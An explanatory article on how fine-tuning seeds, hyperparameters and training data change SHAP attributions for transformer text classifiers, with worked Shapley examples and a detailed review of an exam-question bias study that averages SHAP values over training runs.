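# How Hyperparameters and Training Data Change a Fine-Tuned Model and Its SHAP Values

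## How fine-tuning works and what a SHAP value measures

A language model is first pretrained on a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller set of examples of one task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. The resulting model is often accurate but hard to interpret, because its output depends on hundreds of millions of numerical weights. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a widely used method for explaining single outputs of such a model. It assigns a number to each word of the input, which users read as a measure of how much that word contributed to the output.

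Fine-tuning the same model twice can give different results. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large five times on a set of yes-or-no questions, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Accuracy averaged 85%, with a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point, but two runs still gave different answers to about one question in twenty. When equally accurate models give different answers, the words that matter to those answers may well differ too. If so, part of any explanation reflects the particular run rather than the task.

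### From a pretrained model to a classifier

Much of the research on fine-tuning uses BERT, a model Google released in 2018. BERT splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers that reflects its context. During pretraining, it learns mainly by filling in hidden words. BERT also adds a special token to the front of every text, and that token's numbers serve as a summary of the whole text.

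The model's original output layer fills in missing words, so it can't sort reviews. *Revisiting Few-Sample BERT Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes the common approach, which is to replace that layer with a new one for the task and then train all the weights, old and new. The new layer takes the summary and returns a score for each class. It holds 2,048 of the about 340 million weights, or 0.0006%, in the version of BERT used in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020).

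Training is a loop. The code passes a small batch of examples through the model, measures the error against the correct labels, calculates whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce that error, and adjusts every weight a little. A fine-tuning run is one complete training that produces one final set of weights.

### What the random seed controls

Every run starts from the same pretrained weights, but the new output layer has none, so the code draws its weights at random. Dodge and colleagues drew them from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. The code also shuffles the training examples, so the seed determines which examples share a batch and which come last. Dropout adds a third random element by switching off a random fraction of the model's internal signals at each training step.

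Dodge and colleagues separated the effects of starting weights and data order. They combined 25 sets of starting weights with 25 data orders and trained all 625 models on RTE, a task with about 2,500 training examples in which the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another. The standard deviation of accuracy was 6.9 percentage points over all the runs. It averaged 6.6 points when only the data order varied and 6.7 when only the starting weights varied, so either source alone produces nearly the whole spread. Part of this spread comes from runs that failed and did little better than guessing the most common label. On a sentiment task with 67,000 examples, the standard deviation was only 0.28 points.

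The few weights that start out random can still matter after training, probably because a short run does not move them far enough to erase their starting values. In the standard form of Adam, the usual optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), one update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. Dodge and colleagues' settings give about 470 updates on RTE at a learning rate of 0.00002, so a weight could move about 0.01 even if every update pushed it the same way. That is half the standard deviation of the starting weights. The figure is only a rough guide, because some versions of Adam take larger early steps.

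### Hyperparameters

A hyperparameter is a setting chosen before training begins. The learning rate scales the size of each update. If it is too small, the model barely changes in the time available, and if it is too large, the updates can destroy what the model learned in pretraining. Batch size is the number of examples used to compute each update. Larger batches give a steadier estimate of the right direction for the update, but fewer updates per epoch, which is one full pass through the data.

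These settings interact. The number of updates is the number of examples divided by the batch size, multiplied by the number of epochs. Doubling the batch size on RTE from 16 to 32 therefore cuts the updates from about 470 to about 235. If the learning rate stays the same, this also reduces the total distance the weights can move.

Hyperparameter values differ a good deal between studies. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) used a fifth of the usual BERT learning rate to fine-tune a model that predicts which exam questions favour one group of students over another group of equal ability.

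| Study | Pretrained model | Batch size | Learning rate | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge and colleagues | BERT-large | 16 | 0.00002 | 3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | BERT-large | 32 | 0.00002 at its peak | 3 |
| Maeda and Lu | DeBERTa-v3-large | 8 | 0.000004 | best epoch kept (the 2nd) |

Zhang and colleagues report a peak learning rate because the rate changes during their run. It rises linearly over the first 10% of updates and then falls linearly. The rise, called warm-up, keeps the first updates small while the new output layer is still random and its errors are a poor guide for updating the model.

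Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update, which discourages the model from relying on a few very large weights. Its effect depends on the other settings. Maeda and Lu set it to 0.001. If their optimiser applies decay in the now usual way, shrinking each weight at every update by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay setting, two epochs on their roughly 34,000 training questions would shrink the weights by only about 0.003% in total. The dropout rate, a hyperparameter set to 0.1 in both BERT studies, is the fraction of signals that dropout switches off. The seed determines which signals are switched off. Dropout operates only in training, and in normal use the finished model gives the same output each time for the same text.

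### The composition of the training data

Changing the composition of the training data means changing which examples it includes, their proportions, or their labels. For a classifier of film reviews, a researcher might leave out all reviews of comedies, raise the share of negative reviews from half to three quarters, or reverse the labels on one review in twenty. Shuffling the same reviews changes only their order, which is determined by the random seed.

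The composition of the training set also varies by chance. Maeda and Lu randomly split their questions into about 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, and a different split would have put different questions in the training set. The choice of validation questions also affects the final model, because they used the validation set to decide which epoch's weights to keep.

Changing the training data usually changes other parts of training too. Removing a tenth of the examples also removes about a tenth of the updates, unless the researcher adds epochs to compensate. Removing even one example usually changes how the same seed shuffles the rest. Comparing one run on the old data with one run on the new data therefore mixes the effect of which examples are included with the effect of their order, and separating the two takes several runs on each dataset.

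### The Shapley value

SHAP borrows its arithmetic from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 a way to divide a group's joint earnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to models: the features of the input (here, words) are the members, and the model's output is what they earn. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

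$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the set of all features, *S* is any subset that leaves out *i*, and *f(S)* is the model's output when only the features in *S* are present. The term in brackets is the change in output when *i* is added to *S*. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in *S* come before *i* when all the features are added in random order, so the formula gives the average change from adding *i* over all possible orders.

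Model A is a classifier that outputs the probability that a text is positive. For a two-word text, its output is 0.10 with no words present, 0.50 with word 1 alone, 0.30 with word 2 alone, and 0.90 with both. The words can be added in two orders, each with weight one half. Adding word 1 first raises the output from 0.10 to 0.50, a change of 0.40. Adding it second raises the output from 0.30 to 0.90, a change of 0.60. Its Shapley value is the average of these two changes, 0.5. For word 2, the changes are 0.20 and 0.40, so its Shapley value is 0.3.

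The two values sum to 0.80, which is 0.90 minus 0.10. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, meaning that the values plus the output for an empty input always equal the output for the full input. The two words also interact. Separately they add 0.40 and 0.20, or 0.60 in total, but together they add 0.80. The Shapley formula splits the extra 0.20 equally, so each word's value is 0.10 higher than what the word adds alone.

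Lundberg and Lee also showed that among explanations that are sums of this kind, only the Shapley value satisfies local accuracy and two other conditions: a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context. This uniqueness holds for a given model and a given definition of an absent feature. It does not imply that another model trained for the same task would give similar values.

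### How SHAP handles text

A language model cannot simply run with a word "absent", so every method in this family needs a convention for handling missing words. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, distinguish three: replace the missing feature with a fixed baseline value, average over values drawn from the whole dataset, or average over values that are plausible given the features still present. SHAP's standard treatment of text uses the first. According to the SHAP library's documentation, the code replaces a hidden token with the tokenizer's mask token, or with an ellipsis if the tokenizer has none, and it can collapse a run of hidden tokens into a single mask. It produces one masked text per subset and does no averaging.

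SHAP values therefore depend on the model's outputs for texts with many words missing. Ordinary fine-tuning data contain no such texts, and test-set accuracy does not measure how a model handles them, so two equally accurate models can handle them differently.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation. A text of 20 tokens has over a million subsets, and the number doubles with each further token. For text, the SHAP library by default uses the partition explainer, which arranges the tokens in a tree by joining neighbouring tokens into small groups and those into larger ones, up to the whole text. It then computes what the SHAP documentation calls Owen values. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) defines these in the same way as Shapley values, except that they count only the orders in which the members of each group arrive one after another.

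The restriction can change the values. Fulop (2024), in *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, gives a small example in which the output is 1 when feature 3 is present with at least one of features 1 and 2, and 0 otherwise, so features 1 and 2 are substitutes. Over all six orders of arrival, feature 3 completes the combination in four and features 1 and 2 in one each, so the Shapley values are 2/3 for feature 3 and 1/6 each for features 1 and 2. If features 1 and 2 are grouped, only four orders keep them together. Feature 3 completes the combination in two of those, so its value falls to 1/2 and the other two rise to 1/4 each. Fulop also argues that the usual name, "Owen value", is strictly wrong because Owen's definition has one layer of groups and the explainer's tree has many; the value for nested groups is the Winter value.

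The explainer works down the tree using a rule that *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) gives for trees with two branches at each split. To value a token in the left branch, the explainer computes the token's value once with the entire right branch present and once with it entirely absent, then averages the two. It then splits the left branch and repeats the process until only the token remains. For a balanced tree, the number of model evaluations grows with the square of the number of tokens. This greatly reduces the number of evaluations, but 512 tokens would still require about 260,000.

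In practice the explainer stops early. An older copy of its code, SHAP's *_partition.py*, sets a default limit of 500 evaluations per text. At the limit, the explainer divides any credit it hasn't traced to single tokens among the members of the group that holds it. The same code has a faster option, which Maeda and Lu used under the name fixed_context=1. This option evaluates each group only with the rest of the text in place, then divides any correction needed to reach the right total among the group's members. For model A, the words would first receive 0.60 and 0.40, the drops in output when each is removed from the full text. Their sum is 0.20 too high, so the option subtracts 0.10 from each, which gives 0.5 and 0.3 again. On longer texts, the faster option and the full calculation can give different values.

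### Two places where variation enters

Two sets of SHAP values for the same text can differ because of the trained model or because of the explainer. Changing the seed, a hyperparameter or the training set changes the model's outputs, which changes the SHAP values. SHAP uses only the outputs, so two models with quite different weights would get identical values if they gave the same output on every masked version of the text.

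The explainer can add noise even when the model stays fixed. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, typically evaluates a random sample of the subsets and estimates the values by regression, so repeating it with new samples gives slightly different values. The size of this noise depends on the method and the number of samples. The partition explainer has almost none, because in the older code it uses random numbers only to break ties over which group to split next. Researchers can measure explainer noise by explaining one model several times, and they need to know its size before they attribute a difference between two models to training.

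Even with fixed explainer settings, the explainer can contribute to the difference between two models' SHAP values. The partition explainer builds its tree from the text alone, so two fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model get the same groups of words. But it uses its evaluations first on the groups with the largest effect on the output, which can differ between the copies. Under a tight limit on evaluations, it may give each word in a sentence its own value for one model but give the whole sentence a single shared value for the other. The two models' values then differ more than they would in a complete calculation.

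### Measuring agreement between two models

Suppose two fine-tuning runs give these SHAP values for the same four-word text.

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Second run | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The Pearson correlation measures whether words with above-average values in one run also have above-average values in the other. It runs from −1 to 1, and here it is 0.8. It does not depend on scale, so if every value in the second run were double the value in the first, the correlation would be 1.

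Root-mean-square error (RMSE) measures the typical size of the difference between paired values. It is the square root of the average squared difference. Every difference in the table is 0.1, so the RMSE is 0.1. Unlike the correlation, RMSE is in the units of the model's output, which vary between studies. Maeda and Lu explain predicted probabilities in one of their models, while a worked example in the SHAP documentation explains the logit, the logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.90 is a logit of about 2.2. An RMSE of 0.1 would be a much smaller disagreement in logits than in probabilities.

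Top-*k* overlap is the share of the *k* highest-ranked words that both runs have in common. It is the measure closest to how people use explanations, since most readers look only at the top few words. In the table, the overlap is 0 for *k* = 1, complete for *k* = 2, and two thirds for *k* = 3, so an overlap figure is hard to interpret without its *k*. Some researchers instead divide the number of shared words by the number of distinct words on either list. This ratio, called intersection over union, is two out of four, or 0.5, for *k* = 3.

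## A study of exam questions that trained each model twice

Maeda and Lu fine-tuned their exam-question models more than once and compared the SHAP values, which few researchers do. They were looking for words associated with differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when a question favors one of two equally able groups. The usual analysis needs answers from hundreds of students in each group. A model that predicts DIF from the text alone could flag a question before any student sees it, and SHAP could then show the writer which words to change. The writer would be relying on the SHAP values of particular words, so it matters whether a second training run would give the same values.

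### The questions and the two kinds of model

The main comparison is between girls and boys and covers 42,176 English and mathematics questions from US state exams for grades 3 to 11. About 1,300 students of each sex answered each question. For questions with a right or wrong answer, Maeda and Lu sorted the students into ten ability levels and compared the odds of a correct answer within each level. They combined the results into one odds ratio, α, and calculated the DIF score as −2.35 ln α. A score of 1 means that girls' odds of answering correctly are about 1.5 times those of boys of the same ability, and a score of −1 means the reverse. Reviewers had already screened the questions for bias, and only 6% scored 1 or higher, or −1 or lower.

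The study fine-tuned all the models from DeBERTa-v3-large, a successor to BERT, with a batch size of 8 and a learning rate of 0.000004, and kept the weights from the second epoch. The continuous model predicts a question's DIF score, while the categorical model predicts the probabilities that the question favours girls, boys or neither. The categorical model's training targets allow for uncertainty in the measured scores. For example, a score of exactly 1 is on the threshold between "girls" and "neither", so the target is about 0.5 for each.

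In the categorical model, SHAP gives each token three values, one for each probability. Maeda and Lu merged these into a single value. A token adds a positive amount to it by raising the probability of "girls" and a negative amount by raising the probability of "boys". Maeda and Lu dropped the rest as redundant.

One question asks what a reader can infer about a narrator's feelings towards new travelling companions. Its measured score is 1.04, and two categorical runs gave an average probability of 0.71 that it favours girls. "Narrator", "text" and "summarize" were among the words most strongly associated with girls, and "growth", "equal" and "rounded" were among those associated with boys. Maeda and Lu suspect that most such words mark topics on which the two groups differ, such as writing, rather than unfair wording.

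### Equal accuracy, different SHAP values

The researchers trained each kind of model twice, changing only the random seed. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the test questions' DIF scores that the predictions account for.

| | Continuous model | Categorical model |
|---|---|---|
| R², first and second run | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.31, 0.31 |
| R², average of the two runs | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Correlation of SHAP values between runs | 0.66 | 0.60 |
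| RMSE between runs | 0.016 | 0.0031 |
| Standard deviation of SHAP values, first and second run | 0.020, 0.018 | 0.004, 0.003 |

The two runs are indistinguishable in accuracy, but their SHAP values differ considerably. In the continuous model, the SHAP values average about zero and have a standard deviation of just under 0.02. The typical difference between the two runs is 0.016, which is more than four fifths of the typical size of the values.

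The two runs' predictions seem to have agreed much better than their SHAP values. Maeda and Lu do not give the correlation between the predictions, but their R² figures imply a minimum. Averaging two equally accurate sets of predictions with the same spread multiplies R² by 2/(1 + *c*), where *c* is the correlation between them. If *c* had been 0.66, as it was for the SHAP values, averaging would have raised the continuous model's R² from 0.33 to about 0.40. It stayed at 0.33, so *c* was at least about 0.94, even allowing for rounding. The predictions can agree better than the SHAP values because a text's SHAP values only have to add up to the right total, and two runs can reach nearly the same total through different words.

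The partition explainer, which adds almost no noise of its own, probably contributed little to the disagreement, except perhaps on the longest questions.

A correlation of 0.60 or 0.66 is limited evidence about the words a reader would notice. Most tokens have SHAP values near zero and a few have very large ones, so a small number of extreme tokens can largely determine the correlation. Kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the extremes of a distribution are, was 736 in one categorical run and 399 in the other, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. Maeda and Lu do not report top-*k* overlap, so it is unclear how often the two runs would have highlighted the same words in a given question.

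### How many runs to average

To remedy this, they averaged the SHAP values of the two runs. They estimated the benefit with the Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when it has more questions. Here, training runs take the place of questions.

*An Introduction to Classical Test Theory and Reliability* (Lewis, 2018) gives the derivation step by step. Here, a token's SHAP value in one run is *X* = *T* + *E*, where *T* is the part that would recur in every run and *E* is the part specific to that run. Reliability, ρ, is the variance of *T* divided by the variance of *X*. If two runs share the same *T* and their errors, *E*, are equally large and uncorrelated, the correlation between their SHAP values equals ρ, because *T* is all they have in common. On this reading, about two thirds of the variation in one continuous run's SHAP values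 would recur in another run.

Averaging *k* runs leaves *T* unchanged and divides the variance of *E* by *k*:

$$\rho_k = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Var}(E)/k} = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

For two continuous runs this gives 2 × 0.66 / 1.66, or 0.80, and for two categorical runs 2 × 0.60 / 1.60, or 0.75. Maeda and Lu report the same figures.

The formula also gives the number of runs needed for a chosen reliability. *Generalized reliability based on distances* rearranges it to show that the ratio ρ/(1 − ρ), which compares signal with noise, grows in proportion to the number of measurements averaged. A reliability of 0.90 corresponds to a ratio of 9. One continuous run has a ratio of 0.66/0.34, or 1.94, so reaching 9 takes five runs (4.6 before rounding up). One categorical run has a ratio of 1.5, so reaching 9 takes six.

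| Runs averaged | Reliability, continuous | Reliability, categorical |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The 0.90 target comes from a 1978 textbook by the psychologist Jum Nunnally. *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria* (Lance, Butts and Michels, 2006) revisits the textbook because so many researchers misquote it. Nunnally considered a reliability of 0.80 adequate for basic research, which deals in correlations and group averages, but wanted at least 0.90, and preferably 0.95, where an important decision depends on one particular score. The higher standard applies to a writer who deletes a word because of its SHAP value, since that decision depends on a single value. The typical error in a single value is the standard deviation times √(1 − ρ), which is 0.63 standard deviations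 for one categorical run, 0.50 for the average of two and 0.32 for the average of six.

Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, argues against any universal reliability cutoff in research that compares groups, because the best level depends on the resources that extra measurements require. Here, fine-tuning one model and computing its SHAP values can take several days, which is the main reason Maeda and Lu stopped at two seeds.

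The formula's assumptions look reasonable for runs that differ only in their seed, because the runs are interchangeable and there is no obvious reason for their errors to be correlated. The runs don't have to match perfectly, either. Ellis and Sijtsma (2024), in *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula*, show that if the parts of a test are drawn at random from a large pool, reliability approaches 1 at the rate the formula gives even when the parts are not equivalent. However, their simulations also show that the formula can overestimate reliability when it starts from a short test that measures several things at once.

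A bigger weakness is that the study has only one pair of runs of each kind, so the correlation that goes into the formula comes from a single pair. The test questions contain roughly half a million tokens, which makes the correlation precise for that pair, but another two seeds might have given 0.50 or 0.70. Reaching a reliability of 0.90 would take nine runs at a correlation of 0.50 and four at 0.70.

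Maeda and Lu also found that averaging raised the correlation between a token's SHAP value and its question's DIF score by about 10%, from 0.08 to 0.088 in the continuous model and from 0.18 to 0.20 in the categorical one. They conclude that averaging makes the values more accurate. The rise is close to what the standard formula for the effect of measurement error predicts. In that formula, which Ellis gives, an observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. An increase in reliability from 0.60 to 0.75 should therefore raise the correlation by 12%, and an increase from 0.66 to 0.80 should raise it by 10%. But this agreement isn't independent confirmation, because averaging two runs with equal spread raises their mean correlation with any third variable by exactly the proportion the formula gives.

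### Checking the values against the model

Maeda and Lu used one run of each kind to check whether the two runs might disagree because SHAP describes each model badly. In every question, they replaced the token that had the highest SHAP value with the tokenizer's stand-in for an unknown word and recorded how much the prediction changed. They then did the same for the token with the lowest value. If the SHAP values are right, the prediction should change by about the value of the replaced token.

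For tokens favouring girls, the correlation between the SHAP value and the change was 0.95 in the categorical model and 0.90 in the continuous one. For tokens favouring boys, it was 0.71 (ignoring the sign, which depends on how the study codes boys) and only 0.28. So at least for the strongest words favouring girls, the SHAP values described the model they were calculated for well, though they could still differ in the next run.

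The test is fairly lenient, because replacing one token in an otherwise complete text is close to what Maeda and Lu's faster explainer option does. That makes the 0.28 harder to understand. Maeda and Lu preferred the categorical model, partly because of these results, although its SHAP values agreed less between seeds than the continuous model's did.

### Eight pairs of student groups

Maeda and Lu then trained two categorical models for each of eight pairs of groups and averaged them. The table's third column gives the average number of students from the first-named group who answered each question. The standard error is the average uncertainty in a question's DIF score.

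| Groups | Questions | Students per question | Standard deviation of DIF | Standard error of DIF | R² | Reliability of SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls / boys | 42,176 | 1,323 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Asian / White | 34,515 | 253 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Hispanic / White | 41,695 | 1,014 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| Lower socioeconomic status / others | 42,175 | 1,404 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
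| Black / White | 32,617 | 244 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| English learners / others | 27,089 | 438 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| Students with disabilities / others | 35,049 | 324 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| Native American / White | 4,682 | 166 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The reliabilities appear to be for the average of two runs. The value for girls and boys is 0.75, which matches the averaged categorical model and not the 0.60 between its single runs. If the same is true of the other rows, inverting the formula gives the correlation between single runs as ρ/(2 − ρ), which is 0.44 for students with disabilities and 0.12 for Native American students. At 0.12, the two runs gave almost unrelated values to the same tokens, and reaching a reliability of 0.90 would take about 68 runs. Only one word, "a", met the study's criteria for favouring White students over Native American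 students.

The small training set may be partly to blame, since it has about a ninth as many questions as the one for girls and boys, but the labels are also much worse. Their average standard error, 0.47, is larger than the spread of the scores, 0.40, so there may be hardly any real pattern for the model to learn. The questions also aren't a random sample of the full set, because Maeda and Lu excluded every question that fewer than 100 students in either group had answered.

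Training was probably shorter too. One epoch has about 470 updates for this pair and about 4,200 for girls and boys, so the weights have far fewer chances to change. The resulting model gives nearly the same probabilities for every question, so SHAP has very little to divide among the words. Small random differences in training can then account for most of the SHAP values.

The other seven pairs show no clear relation between the number of questions and reliability. Asian and White students have 34,515 questions and a reliability of 0.75, while Hispanic and White students have more questions (41,695) but a lower reliability (0.70). A direct test of data size would train the model on random samples of 4,682 questions from the data on girls and boys, with their labels unchanged, for enough epochs to match the number of updates on the full dataset.

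### The settings that stayed the same

Maeda and Lu warn that slightly different hyperparameters or training data, and not just the seed, could considerably influence the SHAP values. They did not test this. Every run on girls and boys used the same learning rate, batch size, weight decay and split of the questions into training, validation and test sets.

Comparing two seeds is enough to prove that changing only the seed can alter SHAP values this much without altering accuracy, but it doesn't show how much changing the learning rate would matter. *T*, as defined above, is the part of the SHAP values that recurs under one set of hyperparameters and one training set. A different learning rate could therefore have a different *T*, and averaging more seeds would not remove that difference. Suppose SHAP values at a second learning rate also had a reliability of 0.66, and the recurring parts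 under the two rates correlated at 0.8. SHAP values from one run at each rate would then correlate at 0.8 × 0.66, or about 0.53. The 0.8 is hypothetical, and the actual correlation would have to be measured.

Settings differ between otherwise similar studies. In *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large and seven other models to rate teachers' feedback in mathematics lessons, and used SHAP to find the sentences behind each rating. They used two and a half times the learning rate and ten times the weight decay of Maeda and Lu, and trained for up to ten epochs. For one comparison they averaged several SHAP runs, which can reduce explainer noise. But they report only one fine-tuned version of each model, so readers cannot tell which sentences SHAP would highlight again after a second training run.

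## Theory: why equally accurate models can get different SHAP values

Maeda and Lu's two runs made nearly the same predictions, but SHAP attributed those predictions to different words. This can happen because SHAP values depend on a model's outputs for masked texts, which test accuracy does not measure.

### The difference between two models

The Shapley formula only adds and subtracts model outputs and multiplies them by fixed weights, so it is linear in the model. For two models *f* and *f′* and the same way of hiding words,

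$$\phi_i(f') - \phi_i(f) = \phi_i(f' - f)$$

Here *f′* − *f* is the difference between the models' outputs on each masked text. Applying the Shapley formula to these differences gives the change in each word's SHAP value from *f* to *f′*.

Take model A from the two-word example, and a model B that gives the same output for the complete text.

| Words present | Model A | Model B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
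| None | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Word 1 only | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Word 2 only | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

In model B, word 1 adds 0.20 and word 2 adds 0.60, whichever comes first, so their SHAP values are 0.2 and 0.6. In model A they were 0.5 and 0.3. The models make the same prediction but rank the two words in opposite order. The differences in SHAP values can also be calculated directly from the last column. Word 1 changes the gap by −0.20 when it comes first and by −0.40 when it comes second, an average of −0.30. Word 2 changes it by 0.40 and 0.20, an average of 0.30.

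Local accuracy requires both sets of values to sum to 0.80, so if word 1's value is lower in one set, word 2's must be higher by the same amount. In a text of 20 tokens, local accuracy fixes only the sum, so 19 of the values can vary freely.

Subtracting the formula for word *j* from the formula for word *i* shows which texts decide the ranking:

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-2)!}{(|F|-1)!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S \cup \{j\})\bigr]$$

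The terms for texts with both words visible or both hidden cancel out, so which word ranks higher depends only on texts in which one is visible and the other is hidden. An ordinary test set contains no such texts. With only two words, the sum has one term, which is 0.50 − 0.30 for model A and 0.30 − 0.70 for model B.

Linearity also clarifies what Maeda and Lu did when they averaged SHAP values over two runs. The average is the set of SHAP values for a model that averages the two runs' outputs. For models A and B, that combined model outputs 0.40 for word 1 alone and 0.50 for word 2 alone, and its values are 0.35 and 0.45. They are more reproducible than the values from one run, but someone who uses only model A gets an explanation of a different model, with the words in the opposite order. (With the partition explainer, all this holds exactly only if it evaluates the same masked texts for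 both models.)

### How far the values can move

Lin and colleagues proved a limit on the change. If the two models' outputs never differ by more than ε on the inputs that the explainer uses, and the text has *d* features, then

$$\lVert \phi(f) - \phi(f') \rVert_2 \le 2\sqrt{d}\;\varepsilon$$

The left side is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In the Shapley formula for one word, the weights sum to 1 over the texts that contain the word and to −1 over the texts that don't. If no gap exceeds ε, the word's value can therefore change by at most 2ε, so the left side is at most 2√*d* ε for *d* words. Dividing both sides by √*d* turns the left side into the RMSE, which is therefore at most twice the largest gap.

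For models A and B, the largest gap is 0.40, so the limit on the RMSE is 0.80. The actual RMSE is 0.30. The factor 2√*d* is the same for leave-one-out, which removes one word at a time from the full text, and for the Banzhaf value, which weights all subsets equally, so switching to either method would not lower the limit.

The bound is useful when the gap is known to be small everywhere, as Lin and colleagues mention for accurate compressed copies of a model. Similar test accuracy doesn't guarantee that the gap between two fine-tuned models is small everywhere.

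### Masked texts that are unlike real text

Another of their results, Lemma 4, separates inputs on which the models are known to agree from all others. Suppose the models differ by at most ε within some region, such as the set of realistic texts. Let *Q* be the probability that a text falls in that region after the explainer has filled in the hidden words, and let *B* be the largest size an output can have. Then, for any subset *S* of visible words,

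$$|f(S) - f'(S)| \le \varepsilon\,Q + 2B\,(1 - Q)$$

Outside the region, the only limit is the range of possible outputs. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so 1 can replace 2*B* for a classifier.

SHAP usually makes a single masked text from each subset, so *Q* is 1 or 0 for each subset. The formula still holds on average if *Q* is instead the share of masked texts inside the region, weighted as in the Shapley formula. Doubling the result gives a limit on how much one word's SHAP value can change. The table assumes that the models differ by at most 0.02 on realistic texts.

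| Share of masked texts like real text | Limit on the average gap in output | Limit on the change in one SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 2.00 |

A SHAP value for a probability lies between −1 and 1, so a limit of 2 excludes nothing. Low shares are plausible because the Shapley formula gives the same total weight to each possible number of visible words, and most of these numbers leave much of the text hidden. If a 20-word text counts as realistic with up to two words hidden, the share is 12.5%, and the limit on one SHAP value is about 1.76.

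*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of SHAP, arguing that when a model has not learned from masked inputs, its response to them reflects extrapolation rather than the hidden word's role. BERT is a partial exception because it saw mask tokens throughout pretraining. However, it usually saw only a few per text, and its new output layer was never trained on labeled examples of masked text. Madsen and colleagues, who work at a company that builds interpretable models, propose including masking in training. This should make responses to missing words more meaningful, but two runs could still learn different responses. Their approach hides words the same way in every run, but the weights differ.

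### Three ways to remove a feature

The size of the main bound depends on what replaces a hidden feature. The bound's ε is the largest gap over all possible inputs if the replacement is a fixed baseline or is drawn from the whole dataset (marginal removal), but only over realistic inputs if the replacement is plausible given the visible features (conditional removal).

Lin and colleagues illustrated the difference with two logistic regression models of four features. One model has the coefficients 5, 0, 3 and 1, and the other has 0, 5, 3 and 1. Features 1 and 2 always have the same value, so the two models give identical outputs on all real data. Conditional removal gave the models almost identical Shapley values, but the other two methods could give very different ones.

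The arithmetic is easiest in logits. The features average zero, and the baseline is zero. For an input with all four features equal to 1, the values are:

| Model and removal method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, baseline or marginal | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Second model, baseline or marginal | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Either model, conditional | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 1 |

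Conditional removal gives the two models the same SHAP values because either of the first two features reveals the other. But it also gives feature 2 a value of 2.5 in the first model, which ignores that feature. Conditional values would therefore mislead someone who wants to know what that model uses, though they might be preferable for learning which features carry information about the outcome.

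For text, conditional removal would also need a source of plausible replacement words, such as another language model, and errors in the replacements would affect the SHAP values. Lin and colleagues assume the replacements are exact. Conditional removal does not guarantee that two equally accurate models have similar SHAP values, because the models can still give different outputs for the same text. If one run outputs 0.9 for a single realistic text and another outputs 0.2, ε is at least 0.7, and the limit on the RMSE is at least 1.4.

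### Redundant cues

Words in a text often occur together, and the identical features in this example are an extreme case of this. Suppose that "waste" and "money" appear in a set of film reviews only in the phrase "waste of money", and only in negative reviews. A classifier could rely on "waste", on "money" or on both, and be equally accurate on similar reviews. The two words never appear separately, so the data don't determine which the model should use. SHAP hides one word while leaving the other visible, so its values depend on which words the model relies on.

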